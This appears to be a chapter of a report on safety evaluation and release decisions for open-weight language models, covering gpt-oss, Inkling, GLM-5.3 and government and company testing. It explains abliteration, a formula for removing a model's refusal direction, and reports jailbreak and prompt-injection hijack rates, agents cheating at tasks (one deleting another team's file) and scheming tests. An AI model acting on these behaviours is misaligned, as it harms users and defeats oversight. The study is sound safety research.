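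In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model hadn't refused those tasks, and most of its mistakes were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They think this number of tries might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

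The study also helps explain why filtering seemed ineffective for gpt-oss, a result that puzzled Casper and colleagues. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half. The closed model o4-mini, trained without that cut, did about as well in biology once the researchers had removed both models' refusals. But half of a large dataset may be enough for a model to learn the subject, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document they flagged. OpenAI also used separate filters for hazardous material, and this comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

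Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was small and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and they didn't train the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their biology tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The study gives a much better estimate of what an attacker could achieve than refusal rates do, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

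Using o3 as a yardstick is also questionable, because OpenAI still controls access to it. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because it reaches more people and has fewer controls. If so, an open-weight model somewhat less capable than o3 could pose more risk.

### What the outside reviewers changed

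OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. It corrected a test of laboratory protocols that had overestimated the models' ability, and added a similar test with unpublished questions. It also reported failures caused by refusal separately from those caused by lack of ability.

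OpenAI declined some of the advice. One reviewer wanted the model to make several attempts in every test, with only the best one kept, but the company had tried this in part and expected little gain. It also rejected a suggestion to drop the protocol test from its risk criteria, because no other test covered the same skill.

Seventeen of the recommendations came from METR (2025), which later published its own account. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to state clearly what result would put a model at the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a broader judgement, and later added that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were.

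This is a serious gap, because the study was meant to show that gpt-oss stayed below that level. Outsiders can compare the scores with o3's, but they can't check them against the standard OpenAI applied. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request.

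OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either area, even after the extra training. The company released both models on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues wrote in the original paper that their results contributed to the decision to release. In the 2026 conference version, they instead write that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

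OpenAI later relied on the same study when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. In its technical report, OpenAI reasoned that the earlier results still applied because it had fine-tuned these models from gpt-oss without new biology or cybersecurity data. That seems sensible for a small change, but Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the post-training method or the model's tools. Following that recommendation requires someone to judge which changes are material.

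### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second argument for release was that gpt-oss would pose little marginal risk, meaning that it would add little to the harm people could already do. A model that can write convincing phishing emails, for example, adds little risk if other models write them equally well or if spam filters stop most of them.

The argument for release is that if a dangerous ability is already available for free, withholding one more model that has it prevents little harm and denies people the model's benefits. Like OpenAI, Microsoft made this argument for Phi-3, pointing to larger models and other open information. But Microsoft relied mostly on a general claim, whereas OpenAI tested specific rival models.

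OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect, because the company gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open-weight models, whose real worst case was probably worse than their scores suggest. Models with the same score can still pose different risks. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, models can differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune and how often they make things up. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so more people can run it than a rival that scores the same but needs a whole server.

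The bigger objection is that the baseline changes as other models are released. When SecureBio tested gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available, and the altered gpt-oss generally beat it. Before OpenAI had finished, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and were about as capable as the altered gpt-oss, so the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell even though the model hadn't changed. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

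Small increases can therefore add up. As an invented example, suppose that each new release raises the best open-weight score on a test of dangerous knowledge by three points, and that every developer considers an increase of less than five points negligible. After ten releases, the score has risen by 30 points without any developer reporting a significant increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

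A developer could make the drift visible by reporting the model's worst-case score, its lead over the best model already available, and its lead over a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model of a particular year. The fixed reference would show the 30 points that the usual comparison leaves out. An absolute threshold would also help, but only if the developer publishes it, so that outsiders can tell how close a model is to the limit and whether the developer has moved it.

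When a model's marginal risk is large or uncertain, Tse and colleagues suggest releasing it in stages, and they give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Because of the model's potential for misuse, Z.AI first gave it to selected security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its own service, and published the weights only after the safety tests were complete. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could have withdrawn the model or added a filter if the testers had found a serious problem.

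## Internal audits, release decisions and what is published

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, which required someone to decide after each round of tests whether to widen access. Test results inform that decision but don't settle it. In an internal audit, people inside the company collect the evidence, compare it with agreed criteria and report to someone who can stop the release. Developers of open-weight models need a good audit more than other developers because they can't withdraw a model once it is released. But they publish little about how they make release decisions.

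### The parts of an internal audit

The best-known description of internal auditing is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They took ideas from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where companies have long had to document a product's safety before selling it. Their audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Afterwards the company decides whether to go ahead and what to change first.

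Raji and colleagues designed their stages for AI products in general, so the last column of this table adapts them to open-weight models. Its example is an invented company that wants to publish a coding model but fears that criminals will use it to break into computers.

| Stage | What the auditors do | For the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it has to meet | Decide that the audit covers the weights after hostile fine-tuning, as well as the company's own chat service |
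| Mapping | Find out who built and approved each part, interview them and list ways the system could fail | Learn who chose the training data, who ran the security tests and who can postpone the release |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that the developers should have kept | Obtain filtering records, training logs, the draft model card and outside testers' reports |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Remove the refusals and measure how well the model finds and exploits software flaws |
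| Reflection | Compare the results with the criteria, write a report and plan how to fix the problems | Report that the model exceeds the company's limit on one test, and recommend more filtering or hosted access only |

The scope of an audit can determine its result before any testing begins. If the company limits the audit to its chat service, where a filter blocks suspicious requests, the auditors could do everything properly and still pass a model that is dangerous to publish. Missing documents are also audit findings. If the company says it filtered the training data but has no record of what it removed, its own auditors can't confirm the claim, and outsiders are even less likely to be able to.

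The auditors also need to agree on what kind of attacker to assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Suppose the coding model, without its refusals, can break into a small firm's network only when someone with security training corrects its mistakes. A company worried about beginners would pass the model, but one worried about experienced gangs might not. Zhang wants developers to write the profile down before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a company could look at the results and then pick an attacker the model doesn't help.

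Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, which makes it hard to stay objective. But internal auditors can examine training data, failed experiments and unreleased models, and raise a problem before it harms anyone.

Their report also has to reach someone who can delay or stop the release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the gpt-oss tests, but under the company's Preparedness Framework the group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. One argument for this arrangement is that releasing a model also has benefits, which safety staff may not be best placed to weigh. But it lets leaders who want to launch a product overrule the people who tested it, and outsiders will learn of this only if the company publishes the group's advice.

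Companies' public documents are often vague about such responsibilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies. On risk governance, the best company scored 49%, the worst 7%, and the median was about 20%. Four companies scored zero on whether they assign someone responsibility for each key risk. A framework that matched the best score on every item would reach 75%, so most of the companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. The scores are based on what companies have written, so they may miss responsibilities that a company has assigned but not published.

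### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can also have an outside body check its internal procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its work on AI. The organisation has to:

- define which activities the system covers and who is responsible for them
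- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people
- keep records, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results
- correct the problems it finds.

An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation states which it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. A certification body then examines the documents, interviews staff and checks samples of the records. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks.

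When IBM announced its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025, it described them as the first open models to receive this certification. That wording could mislead readers, because the standard applies to the organisation's management system. A certifier would check whether IBM has a procedure for assessing a new Granite model, whether staff followed it and whether the right person approved the result. The certifier doesn't have to attack the model, and the standard sets no limit on how often a model may give a harmful answer, so a certified organisation could release a model that refuses only half of harmful requests. The certificate also doesn't cover copies that others have fine-tuned.

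The standard leaves the choice of tests largely to the organisation. A company could follow an orderly procedure, conclude that it doesn't need to test its model after hostile fine-tuning, and still be certified. According to the survey by Casper and colleagues, IBM's documentation for Granite 3.3, an earlier model, does not mention such a test, but IBM was the only developer surveyed to devote a whole section to selecting training data for safety.

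A certificate is still useful evidence for some process claims because someone outside the company has confirmed that certain procedures exist and that staff appear to follow them. Few developers of open-weight models can show this. Before relying on a certificate, a reader should check its dates and whether its scope includes the team that trains and releases the models.

### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

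Many large developers now publish policies specifying which test results would change their plans. Zhang describes these as nested if-then commitments, in which the company must add particular safeguards if a model's measured ability passes a threshold. Nearly all the policies set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

When a closed model crosses a lower threshold, the company may simply restrict access to verified users. If it crosses a higher one, the company may decide not to release it publicly, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. A company can't restrict published weights to verified users, so for an open-weight model it has to use the threshold to decide whether to publish the weights, wait, or keep the model on its own servers.

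Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that made such an attack uniquely possible, unless it could reduce the risk. Meta's current policy is its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in a second version. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of developers acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. A developer who can't see how people use a model has good reason to accept less risk when deciding whether to publish it. DeepSeek's risk policy calls for stricter review before the company releases the weights of its strongest models, according to 刘.

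These policies also need a rule for uncertain results. In February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still offer the model on its own service and tighten the safeguards later. With open weights, a developer who publishes unless tests show a danger will release more models than one who publishes only if tests rule the danger out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who argues that current tests can show a danger but cannot rule one out. If that's right, a company that insisted on proof of safety would never publish a strong model, so in practice it has to decide how much doubt to accept. Zhang also notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep to their policies under pressure.

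### The decision to release Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab has publicly explained one such decision. It released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller model on 30 July, the date given in its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). According to Willison's *Inkling* (2026), the larger model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. The company says that neither model is among the most capable, so it mainly considered whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It didn't think matching those models was enough, so it also considered whether Inkling's image and audio inputs and ease of customisation would make a harmful ability easier to use.

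The company's own staff tested three areas. For weapons and cyberattacks, they checked what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. For general misuse, they made direct requests for harmful content and gave the models harmful tasks that involved tools. They also gave the models harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a harmless prompt that looked similar. The pairs help identify models that score well by refusing anything suspicious. In all three areas, the company reports results similar to those of other open-weight models.

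Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's model spec |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

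According to the company's one-sentence summary, the testers did not identify abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The second finding is not very reassuring, because users can remove the safeguards of existing open-weight models too. The summary also doesn't show which finding came from which tester.

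Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by also training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals, which shows what Inkling could already do but not what a skilled attacker could train it to do. This may not matter much in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's extra training made little difference, but it is a larger gap in biology, especially as Thinking Machines promotes Inkling as a base for customisation.

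The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That is plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest model available. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought it looked competitive with the open-weight models coming out of China, which suggests that attackers already had alternatives. But in its explanation, the company gave no scores, didn't name the comparison models and didn't say how large an increase in risk would have been material. It published the explanation on 31 July, after the weights of both models were public, so outsiders couldn't challenge the reasoning before the release.

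In the same post, the company recommends widening access to powerful models in stages. Defenders would get early access through a hosted service to find and fix weaknesses. Selected defenders and researchers could then fine-tune the model or study its internal workings, and the public would get monitored access before the company published the weights. Hosted fine-tuning gives users much of the freedom of open weights, but the provider can still monitor them and cut off their access.

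Thinking Machines skipped most of this staging with Inkling. The weights and hosted fine-tuning became available on the same day, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, although the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing them. A staged release might have been unnecessary if Inkling really added no material risk. For stronger models, the company still has to decide what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and what should pause a release. It has promised a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions, but until it sets them, outsiders can't tell what test result would have stopped it from releasing Inkling's weights.

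### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues, in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, do include a category in which release stops. They sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has added safeguards:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices, and watches for reported problems |
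| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages, for example through a hosted service or to selected researchers |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones the release and reassesses the model |

Under this scheme, only a model rated green gets a full open-weight release, but the developer of a closed model can release a model rated yellow widely behind filters and monitoring.

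To choose a zone, the developer considers four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, society can tolerate a model with somewhat more biological knowledge.

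This reflects risk better than a single test score does. But Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement without a formula, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. They also refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", although published weights reach every society at once. A developer who judged by the best-prepared country would expose the others to more risk, but using the least-prepared as the standard might prevent it from ever publishing anything.

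The framework is also ambiguous about models that only match what is already available. A red line appears to be absolute, so a model that crosses one should stay unpublished even if a rival has released something equally dangerous. Yet Tse and colleagues also write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the second argument for Inkling. The two principles will conflict as soon as one developer publishes a model that crosses a red line, and other developers will then have to choose which principle to follow.

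Under the framework, the amount of checking depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them should go through standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This spares small developers a lot of unnecessary work. However, the leading open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so many of the most important releases will fall between the second and third levels, where the framework doesn't specify how thorough the checks should be.

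Özcan and colleagues had already proposed a tiered system, in which developers would decide how openly to release a model based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case instead of ideology or precedent. The newer framework is more detailed about what a company should organise internally. It points to proposals for an open-source governance committee, a pre-release security assessment and an emergency plan, and recommends giving auditors full access to the model before release. It also extends the duty to companies that adapt or host a model, since they make decisions the original developer can't control.

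### What is known about the release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 before it published the framework, so the release illustrates the approach but does not show that the company followed these rules. Z.AI's release statement is dated 14 August 2026, and the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) puts the model in the same month. The previous version, GLM-5.2, came out in June, so the security partners probably had weeks rather than months to test the new model. That might be enough time to find obvious dangers, but it gives software makers little time to fix flaws that the model could exploit.

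Z.AI had reason for caution because an outside evaluation had found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In their account of GLM-5.3, Tse and colleagues don't name the security partners, describe the tests or say what result would have kept the weights private.

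Less than three months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the published model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. Browser makers often publish the code for a fix before they send the update to users, and an attacker can study that code to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

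This doesn't prove that the staged release failed, since Z.AI's partners may have known about the ability and judged that other models already offered it, or that defenders would benefit more than attackers. Because Z.AI hasn't published what the partners found, outsiders can't tell whether the company accepted this risk or missed it. They can confirm only that Z.AI released the weights after a period of restricted access.

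### What popular model families report

Most developers disclose less than this. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten model families for five kinds of safeguard. They chose the families by downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025.

| Safeguard | Families that mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
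| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Ways to identify or trace copies of the model | None |

Even the six differed in how much detail they gave about their data. IBM wrote a dedicated section, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote about a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences. Some of the longer passages are about safety tuning later in training rather than filtering of the pretraining data.

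Developers may have used a safeguard even where the survey found no mention of it. For example, the survey records no staged release for gpt-oss, but SecureBio tested the model before its release, which is a limited form of early access. Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without reporting it, or effective methods don't exist yet.

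The last explanation fits some rows of the table better than others. Nobody reported training a model to resist tampering, which is unsurprising because current methods fail quickly when other researchers attack them. The explanation fits less well for testing a model after tampering, which takes little compute for a small model. OpenAI showed how to do it for a larger one in August 2025. Several of the ten families came out before then, but developers had known for years that fine-tuning could remove refusals.

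The survey's findings also apply more to popular models than to dangerous ones. One of the ten, LLaDA-8B, is a small research model, and its developers may reasonably have seen no need for a staged release. Such a model would need only simplified checks by the standards of Tse and colleagues.

A later review of more models reached a similar result. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues examined 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. They note that developers designed most evaluation practices for closed models, which leaves out risks specific to open weights, and they propose four criteria for evaluations that take those risks into account. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

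Stephen Casper worked on both studies, so they aren't entirely independent, and developers might dispute the RAND criteria. But the studies used different samples, and other documentation is often missing too. Only about a fifth of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined came with a usage policy.

### What later releases changed

Both reviews ended before the summer of 2026, and developers have since reported more. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with its refusals removed. Z.AI, whose documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards in the table, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot said it had removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and gave a figure for the effect. These releases show that large developers can take and report such steps, but none of these companies has published a complete account of its release decision. The table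 compares OpenAI with the two companies that gave outsiders early access. The last column relies on Tse and colleagues' account of GLM-5.3.

| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Inkling (July 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with refusals removed | Yes, with extra training in biology and hacking | Yes | None described |
| Outside involvement before release | Three named reviewers, one of which also tested the model | Four named testers | Unnamed security partners |
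| Staged access | None reported | Weights and hosted fine-tuning on the same day | Yes |
| Scores from dangerous-ability tests | Published | None in the company's explanation | None described |
| Result that would have blocked release | "High" ability, without published cut-off scores | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's account is the oldest of the three but still the most useful to an outsider, because anyone who disagrees with the company can point to a particular test or comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* even has a section on recommendations that the company did not adopt.

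Willison wrote on 16 July, as soon as Inkling's documentation appeared, that the model card was much shorter than usual for an American lab and that the linked document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest". By his summary, that document says little more than that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, and that some of it may be under copyright. Readers couldn't use that to check whether the company had filtered out anything dangerous.

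Thinking Machines also published a document for the European market, *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reviewed it five days after the release. In its review, *Inkling* (2026), the lab gave the section with general information about the model 46 out of 100 for clarity and 77 for completeness. Axios reported that the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so testers know of one model whose behaviour Inkling may have picked up.

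Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, the Hugging Face page for a compressed version of the Inkling model, is short, but its safety section covers a wide range of tests. The company checked whether Inkling flattered or manipulated users, encouraged emotional dependence or confirmed delusions. Outside testers also held long conversations with it to find problems that appear only over time. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, advises anyone who deploys it to add content filters, monitoring and human oversight for high-stakes uses.

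A list of the subjects a company tested shows only that testing took place. To repeat a test or question the release decision, outsiders would need to know which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they made, what they counted as a failure and what the model scored. They would also need the comparison models' scores and the limit the company set beforehand. A company might worry that publishing all this would help attackers, and for biology it may be right to keep the questions and the model's answers private. It could still publish the scores and the limit, which are of little use for building a weapon.

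## What outsiders can test on the downloaded weights

Outsiders can make up for some of this missing documentation by testing the downloaded model themselves. They can measure how it behaves, repeat one another's measurements and try attacks that the developer never reported, but they can't recover the developer's own test conditions or release limits.

### What the weights add to a chat window

Someone who uses a model through a chat window can only send prompts and read answers, which auditors call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an audit limited to this can mislead. The auditors see only the failures that their own prompts trigger, can't study parts of the system separately, and learn little about why a failure happens or how to fix it. The paper's terms for other kinds of access help to show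 what a download provides:

| Access | What the tester can do | Does a download provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Yes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each token | Yes |
| White-box | Read and change the weights, follow the internal activity, fine-tune the model | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, internal test results and other records | Only if the developer publishes them |

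The simplest advantage of downloaded weights is that they don't change. A company can update a hosted model overnight, and a tester who then gets a different answer may not know why. Two laboratories can check that they downloaded the same weights by each computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing the results.

Outsiders can also repeat a test exactly. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A tester who runs the software can fix the random numbers or always take the most likely token. The hardware and settings must also match, because changing them can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round their results, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and change which token is picked when the choice is close.

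A tester can use the model's output probabilities to measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. Suppose a model almost always refuses a request, and the tester wants to know how often it would begin its answer with "Sure, here" instead. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.002, the comma after it 0.9, and "here" after that 0.8, the whole opening has a probability of 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00144, so it would appear about once in 700 answers. The calculation takes one run of the model but covers only one opening, and a harmful answer could start in many other ways.

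White-box access lets researchers look at what happens between prompt and answer. Each layer of the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, its internal activity. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged this activity over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. In 13 open chat models, the resulting direction largely controlled refusal. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activity at some point, then

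h′ = h − (h · r) r

removes the part of h that lies along r and keeps the rest. A model altered in this way rarely refuses. People call the technique abliteration, and it needs no harmful training examples. An auditor can use the same measurement differently, for instance to check whether activity along r rises on a request that the model goes on to answer.

The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. It values the audits because prompts and answers can't show what a modified copy would do. But the main government evaluations have mostly tested models as released.

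### What government evaluators found

In September 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

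According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the companies' services. That can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because the other three American models are closed.

Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, both solved 40%, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But on one mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5 91.8%. CAISI also asked politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the matches.

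The most detailed of these evaluations is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers with the settings the developer recommends, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
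|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software benchmark it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Because the benchmark is private, no developer can have trained on its questions, but nobody outside CAISI can repeat the test either.

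In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a task was worded. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI had it build attacks step by step as an agent, with no stated malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks. A developer could therefore mislead readers by accurately reporting only the first result.

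CAISI did not test copies with their refusals removed, which is surprising because it already had the weights on its servers. It acknowledges that abliteration works on open-weight models and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse this one. In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public does, with the companies' filters switched on, so some of their advantage may come from the filters.

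CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, before the company released its weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the main exercise, a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable corporate network. After the evaluators gave it a foothold in the network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

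According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not block the hacking.

CAISI's estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the model and subject. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to a model from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In hacking, the area that worries security officials most, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model from February 2026, a gap of about four months. Hugging Face's figure of two to five months, mentioned at the start, is based on different tests.

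The American government has a political stake in these results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". The announcement reports whether models agreed with Chinese government narratives, but reports no similar test for American government narratives. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, which doesn't help the political case against Chinese models. Anyone who suspects bias can download the Chinese models and rerun the public benchmarks, but has to trust CAISI's results on the private ones.

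### Company trackers

Private companies publish comparisons too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, both open and closed. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and keep the questions private.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat at ordinary work. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the closed models Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) cheated more often. These figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами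 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones against prompt injections. Within 15 different attacks, an attacker had a 94.3% chance of hijacking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and a 64.7% chance with Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations and keeps editorial control, InternetUA reports. But it has ties to companies it ranks. It developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, and its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan researchers also published a study of prompt injection with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the UK institute (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The company also sells protection against the attacks it measures. None of this shows that the results are skewed,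 and Nvidia's poor score suggests that partners don't get favourable treatment. But readers can't check for themselves because the questions are private.

Cisco, another security vendor, has a similar commercial interest. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), its researchers ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The models are public, so anyone who suspects a vendor of exaggerating can at least run their own attacks.

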